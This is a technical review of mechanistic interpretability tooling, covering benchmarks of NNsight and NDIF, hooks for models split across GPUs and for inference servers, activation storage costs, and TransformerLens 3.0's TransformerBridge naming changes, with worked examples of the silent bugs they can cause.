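TransformerLens took more than three times as long as NNsight to load the 8B model, probably because it converts the weights to its own format. The paper treats the results as comparable apart from this difference. But TransformerLens also took nearly three times as long to patch GPT-2 XL, which the paper doesn't explain. On the two larger models it was slightly faster than NNsight.

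These benchmarks measured time and not memory, so they don't show how much NNsight saves by discarding values early.

A second set of tests compared NDIF with running NNsight on the researchers' own machine:

| | Own machine | NDIF |
|---|---|---|
| Loading Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 s | 0.5 s |
| Patching Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 s | 1.00 s |
| Loading Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 s | 0.7 s |
| Patching Llama 3.1 70B | 1.99 s | 2.37 s |

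The paper's claim that remote execution improves runtime for models of 3 billion parameters or more is true only if loading time is included. In its results for the OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, the patching step itself was slower on NDIF at every size.

With the 70B model, NDIF saves 42.9 seconds of loading and adds 0.38 seconds to each patching run. For someone with suitable GPUs, running the model locally would therefore take less total time after about 114 runs, though grouping runs into a session could reduce NDIF's overhead. NDIF mainly benefits people who don't have those GPUs.

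### Did infrastructure keep researchers on small models?

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also surveyed which models interpretability researchers study. They started with the 411 works cited in Ferrando and colleagues' 2024 primer and removed surveys, papers from before 2019, and papers without experiments on open-weight transformers. For each of the remaining 184 papers, they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

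Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that score below 40% on MMLU, although much stronger open models had become available. The median newly released open model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the research papers in 2019 and 2020, and 10.3 times as large by 2024.

The paper suggests that engineering and infrastructure may be part of the reason. The survey is consistent with that, but it has no data on why researchers chose their models or what hardware they had. Some people study GPT-2 small because they can compare their results with a known circuit, and they might do so even with unlimited GPUs. Others may only need a simple model to test a new method. The sample also comes from one primer's reference list, and some scores are estimates based on model size, mostly for older models like BERT.

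Following researchers before and after they got access to a service like NDIF would give better evidence. If infrastructure were the main obstacle, they should move to larger models soon afterwards.

### Hooks on models split across GPUs

A hook on a large model may capture only part of an activation. Suppose four GPUs share an MLP layer with 14,336 neurons. Each GPU computes 3,584 of them, so an ordinary hook on one GPU misses three quarters of the layer. If the hook is used to find the layer's most active neuron, it may return the wrong one without raising an error.

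FlexModel collects the pieces of a split tensor, passes the complete tensor to the user's function and splits the result again. The user supplies the module's name and the full size of any axis that is split. Garçon already did similar work inside Anthropic, but FlexModel made this capability available for ordinary PyTorch models in 2023.

*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) presents hookbox, a newer system that also collects split activations. Users can turn each hook on or off separately, and hooks that are off add no overhead. Training programs often save memory by discarding activations and computing them again for the backward pass. Hooks would then run twice and double any running total, so hookbox skips them during the recomputation.

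Pettyjohn and colleagues used hookbox to train lenses, versions of the logit lens with a learned correction for each site. For Llama 3.3 70B they trained 482 lenses, six in each of the 80 layers and two outside them. Reading all these sites takes 482 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or 7.9 MB, per token. A full cache for a model of this shape takes about 69 MB per token for a 2,048-token sequence.

In an 8B model, they compared how much toxic language the lenses detected at each type of site with how much toxicity fell when they edited that site. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.43. The lenses detected the least toxic language at MLP outputs, but editing those outputs reduced toxicity the most. A correlation across only six types of site is weak evidence, but it suggests that a researcher who saves only the sites where a behavior is easiest to see could miss the best place to change it.

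### Hooks inside an inference server

Companies usually run models on inference engines, programs designed to serve many users quickly. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plug-in that adds hooks to vLLM, a popular engine. A configuration file lists the layers, heads and positions to capture. An example file for detecting prompt injection (text that tries to hijack a model's instructions) lists 41 heads and sets the plug-in to capture queries only at the last token.

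The plug-in saves queries and keys and recalculates the attention weights afterwards, which avoids much of the conflict between hooks and fused attention. For one layer of Llama 3.1 8B at 8,192 tokens, the queries and keys take 84 MB, compared with 8.6 GB for the full tables. Recalculating only the last token's attention requires the keys and a single query, which take about 17 MB. The method can read attention but can't edit it, because the recalculation happens after the layer has run.

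To run faster, vLLM records a fixed sequence of GPU operations, called a CUDA graph, and replays it without going back to Python for each step. An ordinary PyTorch hook is Python code, so it wouldn't run during a replay. Version 1 of the plug-in therefore builds the copying step into the graph and sets aside memory for the results in advance. Ko and colleagues describe the slowdown in text generation as small, but they still advise using as few hooks as possible.

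### Storing activations for sparse autoencoders

Training a sparse autoencoder takes activations from a huge amount of text, so even a single site can be expensive to store. For a site of width 4,096 and one billion tokens, the calculation is

1,000,000,000 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 8.2 TB

The text takes 4 GB when stored as four-byte token IDs. Saving all 33 residual stream states of the 8B model would take 270 TB.

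The alternative is to store only the text and run the model whenever the autoencoder needs activations. A forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations for the 8B model and a billion tokens. On a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second, this would take about 11 hours, or about half that if the run stops at a site in the middle layer. Reading the 8.2 TB of cached activations from a disk at 2 GB per second would take a little over an hour.

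Storing activations saves no computation for a single autoencoder, because the model has to produce them once anyway. Storage becomes worthwhile when researchers train many autoencoders on the same site at different times. If they can train all the autoencoders at once, the program can pass each batch of activations to every autoencoder and then delete it. They still need a buffer in memory to mix tokens from different texts, but the activations for a million tokens take only 8.2 GB.

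Pettyjohn and colleagues trained their lenses while the model ran. Their 70B training run used about 98 million tokens, and storing the activations from all 482 sites would have taken about 776 TB.

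## The same names over native model code, 2024 to 2026

NNsight and FlexModel attach hooks to a model's published code. `HookedTransformer` instead loads published weights into its own shared transformer implementation, which became hard to maintain because every new architecture had to fit into it. Contributors had to reproduce each new kind of attention or normalization by hand, and any difference from the Hugging Face version was a possible bug. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) reports that support for new models lagged behind the field and that requests for particular models kept growing.

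Using a model's native code avoids rewriting the model but loses the shared names. In NNsight, the path to a layer uses the names the model's programmers chose. *Penzai + Treescope* (Johnson, 2024) locates activations by selecting parts of a model by type, such as every softmax inside an attention layer. This works only if the model is built from suitable parts.

### One set of names over NNsight

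nnterp, which Dumas described in a November 2025 paper, puts a single naming scheme on top of NNsight. The following code works on GPT-2, and changing the model's name is enough to run it on LLaMA or Gemma:

```python
model = StandardizedTransformer("gpt2")
with model.trace("Hello world"):
    resid = model.layers_output[5].save()
```

The renaming uses a dictionary for each architecture. For GPT-2, `h` becomes `layers`, `attn` becomes `self_attn` and `transformer.ln_f` becomes `ln_final`. The original names still work, and users can write their own dictionary for a model that nnterp doesn't recognize.

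A wrong entry in such a dictionary could send a researcher to the wrong tensor, so nnterp runs four checks whenever it loads a model:

- Module outputs have the expected shapes.
- Attention weights add up to 1.
- Edits to activations change the model's output.
- Skipping layers preserves causality, meaning that no position depends on later ones.

Dumas describes these as sanity checks, not guarantees. A shape check, for example, can't distinguish an attention output from an MLP output, because both have one vector of the same width at each position.

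The scheme covers fewer sites than TransformerLens. It includes the inputs and outputs of layers, attention modules and MLPs, and the attention pattern for most of the 26 model classes that Dumas lists. At publication, it had no standard names for queries, keys, values, MLP neurons or the router scores of mixture-of-experts models, in which a small network sends each token to a few of many MLPs. Researchers could still look for these under their native names, but an experiment like the 2022 circuit study, which patched the queries of individual heads, would have needed separate code for each architecture.

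The attention pattern is also less secure than the other sites, because it can disappear if Hugging Face renames the variable that nnterp reads.

### The change in Transformers 4.54

Native code can also change in ways that raise no error. Llama and Qwen layers in Hugging Face's Transformers library used to return a tuple whose first item was the residual stream. From version 4.54, they returned the stream itself. According to Dumas, this change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

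The bugs were silent because `output[0]` is valid Python in both cases. On a tuple, it means the first item. On a tensor, it means the first entry along the first axis, which is the first prompt in the batch. Suppose a researcher runs eight prompts of 20 tokens through Llama 3.1 8B and has a steering vector `v`, a vector that pushes the model towards some behavior when added to the stream:

| Code | If the layer returns a tuple | If it returns a tensor |
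|---|---|---|
| `output[0]` | Stream for all eight prompts, [8, 20, 4096] | Stream for the first prompt, [20, 4096] |
| `output[0][:, -1]` | Last position of every prompt, [8, 4096] | Last coordinate at every position of the first prompt, [20] |
| `output[0][:] += v` | Steers all eight prompts | Steers only the first prompt |

The last row is especially misleading. If steering raises a score by 8 points on each prompt, the average over the batch should rise by 8, but with the newer library it would rise by 1. The researcher might then conclude that steering hardly works.

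The NNsight example in the previous section also takes `output[0]` and then `[:, -1]`. It measures the length of one 4,096-number vector only if the layer returns a tuple. If the layer returned a tensor, the same code would measure the length of a vector containing one coordinate from each position.

nnterp's loading checks caught the change on the day of the release. Its `layers_output` also handles both cases, so users don't need to know what a layer returns.

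### TransformerBridge

TransformerLens took a similar approach in version 3.0, which Larson announced on April 17, 2026. Its new `TransformerBridge` class loads the Hugging Face model and places hook points around its parts:

```python
bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache("Hello world")
```

Each architecture has an adapter, a file that maps its modules to a common set of parts: embeddings, blocks, attention, MLPs and normalization. The bridge puts a wrapper around each part. In the simplest case, the wrapper passes the input through a hook point called `hook_in`, runs the native module, and passes the result through another called `hook_out`.

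Larson gives the total as 48 architectures and 9,000 models, compared with about two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out. Contributors have not fully tested all of these models, and the library's model list shows which ones they have verified from end to end. During the beta, the previous maintainer, Bryce Meyer, described "hypothetical support" for almost 5,000 models, compared with 200 in version 2, in an update on the funding site Manifund. Larson was also building a tool that uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to draft new adapters.

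A wrapper around a module can't access the values computed inside it, so the bridge must still redo some calculations. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package* lists several examples. For GPT-2, the bridge splits the joint query, key and value matrix into separate parts. For CodeGen, a family of models for writing programs, it rebuilds the whole attention calculation so that every hook runs. Contributors still maintain some rewritten code, though much less than before. A test suite compares each adapter's outputs with Hugging Face's.

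The outputs may still not match a normal run exactly. The bridge's source code, published by TransformerLens, forces the slower "eager" form of attention so that hooks can capture attention scores and patterns. In 32-bit precision, the outputs can differ by about 0.001 from those of Hugging Face's default version, so a fair comparison needs eager attention in both models.

Changes in Hugging Face's code affect the bridge too. The attention wrapper for the MPT model family, for example, must return two items with Transformers 5 or later and three with earlier versions. Unlike in an ordinary experiment, the maintainers can fix such a problem once for everyone.

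### Old names and new names

In the old scheme, `hook_resid_pre` and `hook_mlp_out` each name a particular activation. The bridge gives most parts the same two hook points, `hook_in` and `hook_out`, and the path identifies the activation. The following table for GPT-2 comes from the lists of aliases (alternative names) in the library's code. The aliases for queries, keys, values and z are in the `transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.attention` module.

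| Activation | Old name | New name |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | `hook_embed` | `embed.hook_out` |
| Position embedding | `hook_pos_embed` | `pos_embed.hook_out` |
| Stream entering the block | `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` | `blocks.0.hook_in` |
| Queries | `blocks.0.attn.hook_q` | `blocks.0.attn.q.hook_out` |
| Keys | `blocks.0.attn.hook_k` | `blocks.0.attn.k.hook_out` |
| Values | `blocks.0.attn.hook_v` | `blocks.0.attn.v.hook_out` |
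| Attention scores | `blocks.0.attn.hook_attn_scores` | Unchanged |
| Attention pattern | `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` | Unchanged |
| z | `blocks.0.attn.hook_z` | `blocks.0.attn.o.hook_in` |
| Attention output | `blocks.0.hook_attn_out` | `blocks.0.attn.hook_out` |
| Stream between attention and MLP | `blocks.0.hook_resid_mid` | `blocks.0.ln2.hook_in` |
| Neurons before GELU | `blocks.0.mlp.hook_pre` | `blocks.0.mlp.in.hook_out` |
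| Neurons after GELU | `blocks.0.mlp.hook_post` | `blocks.0.mlp.out.hook_in` |
| MLP output | `blocks.0.hook_mlp_out` | `blocks.0.mlp.hook_out` |
| Stream leaving the block | `blocks.0.hook_resid_post` | `blocks.0.hook_out` |

The new names are easy to derive from the structure of the model. For example, z is the input to the output matrix, `o`, so its name is `attn.o.hook_in`. But the end of a name no longer identifies the activation. In the old scheme, `name.endswith("hook_resid_post")` selects one site per block, while in the new one `name.endswith("hook_out")` selects about a dozen, including the queries, the normalized stream and the MLP output.

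Old and new names can also mix within one experiment. A hook function attached to `blocks.5.hook_resid_pre` receives a hook point whose `name` is `blocks.5.hook_in`. The activation patching code shown earlier uses `clean_cache[hook.name]`, which still works with a full cache because the bridge saves the tensor under both names. But if a filter such as `name.endswith("resid_pre")` selected the activations to cache, the tensor would be saved only under the old name and the lookup would fail.

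Some details changed after TransformerLens 3.0 (a package listing shows version 3.1.0). According to Larson's announcement and the migration guide, loading no longer accepts `n_devices`, which splits a model across GPUs, or `n_ctx`, which sets the maximum length, but the later source code accepts both.

The meaning of `hook_mlp_in` also changed. In `HookedTransformer`, the name refers to the residual stream before LayerNorm. An earlier alias list for TransformerLens's block wrapper pointed it to the MLP module's own input, which has already passed through LayerNorm. A researcher who subtracted a head's output there would have subtracted an unnormalized vector from a normalized one. A later list drops the alias, and the newer code places `hook_mlp_in` before LayerNorm in compatibility mode, as in the old library.

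### What the source code settles

The documentation is inconsistent about when the old names work. According to the migration guide, existing code can use them without changes, but the TransformerLens compatibility and hook guides tell users to call `bridge.enable_compatibility_mode()` first.

The source code agrees with the migration guide. The bridge registers the aliases when it loads a model, and `hook_dict` adds them to the list of hook points each time a program reads that list. `run_with_cache` and `run_with_hooks` look up names there without requiring compatibility mode, so `cache["blocks.0.hook_resid_pre"]` works on a newly loaded bridge. `hook_z` also has a separate axis for heads without compatibility mode, although the compatibility guide lists that axis among the mode's effects.

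Compatibility mode changes the model's weights by default, so someone who turns it on only to use the old names will also change the cached values. Setting `no_processing=True` leaves the weights unchanged.

TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* contains a different mistake. It lists both `hook_attn_out` and `hook_resid_mid` as old names for `attn.hook_out`, but they are different tensors. In the earlier single-coordinate example, the stream starts at 2.0 and attention adds 0.5, so `hook_attn_out` is 0.5 and `hook_resid_mid` is 2.5. In the code, `hook_attn_out` is an alias for `attn.hook_out` and `hook_resid_mid` is an alias for `ln2.hook_in`, as in the table above.

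The page describes `attn.hook_out` as the "residual stream after attention", which may explain the confusion. An automated shape test wouldn't catch the error, because both tensors have shape [B, P, 768]. If a researcher saved `hook_resid_mid` and patched it into `attn.hook_out`, the model would add the whole stream to itself, and the coordinate would become 2.0 + 2.5 = 4.5.

The aliases show which tensor a researcher will read at `hook_resid_mid`, but they don't fully show what editing it will do. This alias refers to the input of a LayerNorm. Native GPT-2 code passes the residual stream to this LayerNorm and also keeps it for the addition after the MLP. A hook that returns a new tensor could therefore change what the MLP reads without changing the stream, whereas in `HookedTransformer` the edit changes both. TransformerLens describes the block wrapper as placing hooks at the same positions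 as the old library. A researcher can check this by using a hook to replace `hook_resid_mid` with zeros, after which `hook_resid_post` should equal `hook_mlp_out`.

### One name, two sets of numbers

Even when an old name points to the right place, the tensor there may differ from the one in `HookedTransformer`, because the old loader folds LayerNorm and centers the weights by default, while the bridge keeps the published weights.

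The difference is visible in a tiny model whose residual stream has two coordinates and whose vocabulary has two tokens, A and B. The attention layer writes (1, −1) to the stream, the MLP writes (4, 2), and the embedding contributes nothing. The final LayerNorm has a learned scale of (3, 1) and no shift. The unembedding column is (1, 0) for A and (0, −1) for B.

With the raw weights, the final stream is (5, 1). Its mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 2, so the normalized vector is (1, −1). Multiplying by the learned scale gives (3, −1), and the logits are 3 for A and 1 for B.

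Processing changes three things:

1. Centering the weights that write to the stream turns the MLP's output into (1, −1). The stream becomes (2, −2), which still normalizes to (1, −1).
2. LayerNorm folding multiplies the unembedding columns by the learned scale, giving (3, 0) for A and (0, −1) for B.
3. Centering the unembedding subtracts the average of the two columns, (1.5, −0.5), from each. This leaves (1.5, 0.5) for A and (−1.5, −0.5) for B, so the logits are 1 and −1.

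The difference between the logits is 2 in both cases, so the probabilities are the same. Almost everything else differs:

| | Raw weights | Processed weights |
|---|---|---|
| MLP output | (4, 2) | (1, −1) |
| Final stream | (5, 1) | (2, −2) |
| Length of the stream | 5.10 | 2.83 |
| Logits of A and B | 3 and 1 | 1 and −1 |
| Probability of A | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Attribution to attention | 0 | 1 |
| Attribution to the MLP | 3 | 1 |

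The last two rows use the earlier formula for direct logit attribution. The MLP appears to make the entire contribution when the weights are raw, but the two layers contribute equally when the weights are processed.

The processed result is correct, since its contributions add up to the logit difference of 2, while the raw ones add up to 3. A researcher can also get the right answer from raw weights by subtracting each output's mean, multiplying the result by the learned scale, and then applying the formula. For the MLP, this turns (4, 2) into (1, −1) and then (3, −1), which gives an attribution of (3 − 1) / 2 = 1.

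Processing has less effect in models that use RMSNorm, such as Llama. The library can't center the residual stream in these models without changing their predictions, so the stream is the same with or without processing, up to rounding. Direct logit attribution still needs the learned scale.

Some models also limit the size of their logits by passing them through tanh, which flattens large values. The bridge skips centering the unembedding for these models. Centering would subtract the same constant from every logit before tanh, which would change the differences between the final logits, and so the probabilities.

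Compatibility mode changes the weights in place, so recovering the raw weights requires reloading the model. The guide warns against enabling the mode twice, because the second call repeats the centering. To compare raw and processed activations, a researcher can save the raw ones first or load two copies of the model.

### Names without a clean equivalent

Some models have no activation that matches an old name. In others, the name exists but refers to something different:

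| Old name | Model | What the bridge provides |
|---|---|---|
| `hook_resid_mid` | GPT-J, Pythia, Phi and others with parallel blocks | Nothing |
| `hook_q_input`, `hook_k_input`, `hook_v_input` | DeepSeek V2, V3 and R1 | Nothing |
| The same three names | Post-norm models, such as OLMo 2 | The stream after attention |
| `attn.hook_result` | DeepSeek V2, V3 and R1, and CodeGen | The whole attention output, not split by head |
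| `mlp.hook_pre`, `mlp.hook_post` | Mixture-of-experts layers | The layer's input and output, not its neurons |

**Parallel blocks.** In GPT-2, the MLP reads the stream after attention has added to it. In a parallel block, both read the stream that enters the block:

x₁ = x₀ + attention(x₀) + MLP(x₀)

The model never computes x₀ + attention(x₀) as a separate step, so it has no `hook_resid_mid`. The old library omitted the name for these models too. But on a bridge, `run_with_hooks` skips any name it can't find and raises no error. An experiment that tried to remove information at `hook_resid_mid` in Pythia would leave the model unchanged and might seem to show that the information didn't matter.

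DeepSeek's models compress the residual stream into a shorter vector, normalize that vector and expand it into queries, whereas GPT-2 gets queries by multiplying the normalized stream by one matrix. In DeepSeek's models, keys and values share a separate compression step. Researchers can't give keys and values different versions of the stream at that shared step, so the split inputs used to test composition don't apply.

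The usual query, key and value matrices are missing as well. The product of the compression and expansion matrices gives the queries only up to a scale factor, which changes with the input because of the extra normalization. Elhage and colleagues' QK matrix therefore has no exact counterpart in these models. The bridge still reads z from the usual place, the input to the output matrix.

GPT-2 normalizes the input to each layer, while post-norm models such as OLMo 2 normalize its output. In compatibility mode, the bridge attaches `hook_q_input` to the normalization step, so in OLMo 2 the hook reads the stream after attention has run. An edit there would be too late to affect that layer's queries.

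In mixture-of-experts layers, `mlp.hook_post` has the width of the residual stream, so a search for the neurons that respond most strongly to some text would run without an error but rank coordinates of the layer's output instead. In a DeepSeek model, code that selects head 3 with `result[:, :, 3]` would get the fourth coordinate of the attention output. Writing `result[:, :, 3, :]` is safer because it raises an error when the head axis is missing.

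The position embedding hook has a related problem. If the model has no table of position vectors, the bridge's code falls back to using the output of the rotary module for `hook_pos_embed`. That output is the cosines and sines for rotating queries and keys. The model never adds them to the residual stream, so a decomposition that summed every tensor with an embedding name would be wrong for these models.

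### Uniform names or native ones

The main argument for uniform names is that they let researchers run the same experiment on many models and compare the results. They also give everyone one place to fix a problem such as the Transformers 4.54 change. About four years of tutorials, circuit studies and autoencoder labels use the TransformerLens names, and aliases keep that work usable.

Native names lead directly to the code that computes an activation, so a researcher can check what it is. They also work as soon as a model is released, before anyone has written an adapter. Because they don't imply that two models are alike, a missing activation is obvious. For example, a researcher reading Pythia's code would see that attention and the MLP run in parallel, which they might miss when looping over `hook_resid_mid`.

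Most of the old uniform names in TransformerLens describe an activation's role, such as the vector that attention adds to the residual stream, while the new ones describe a location in the code, such as the output of the attention module. In GPT-2, these two examples are the same tensor. In models such as Gemma 2, another normalization comes between the attention module and the stream, so `attn.hook_out` isn't the vector added to the stream. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.base module*, an adapter can handle this kind of case by pointing `hook_attn_out` to `ln1_post.hook_out`, the output of that normalization.

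The two schemes also differ in models that use AltUp, which keeps several residual streams side by side. In these models, `hook_in` holds all the streams, while `hook_resid_pre` holds only the active one.

Larson recommends the new names for new code. They work well for reading a module's input or output, but analyses that treat the residual stream as a sum depend on each activation's role, and for these the old names are safer where an adapter has set them correctly. Larson expects the old names to remain as aliases throughout version 3 but lists them as a candidate for removal in version 4. TransformerLens' *Model Tables* says that `HookedTransformer` itself will be removed in the next major version. If the aliases are removed too, the library will need another way to identify what each layer adds to the stream.

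Whichever names a researcher uses, a short test can confirm that they refer to the right tensors:

```python
total = (cache["blocks.5.hook_resid_pre"]
         + cache["blocks.5.hook_attn_out"]
         + cache["blocks.5.hook_mlp_out"])
torch.testing.assert_close(total, cache["blocks.5.hook_resid_post"])
```

In the single-coordinate example, this gives 2.0 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, the correct value. If `hook_attn_out` mistakenly held the stream after attention, the total would be 3.5 and the test would fail. The test would also fail in Gemma 2 if `hook_attn_out` pointed to the attention module's output before the extra normalization. Parallel blocks pass because they use the same sum. BERT fails even with correct names because it normalizes the stream itself after each addition.

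The test can't distinguish raw weights from processed ones, because the sum holds for both. Researchers who publish activations or train autoencoders on them therefore need to state which weights they used, along with the hook name and the versions of TransformerLens and Transformers.
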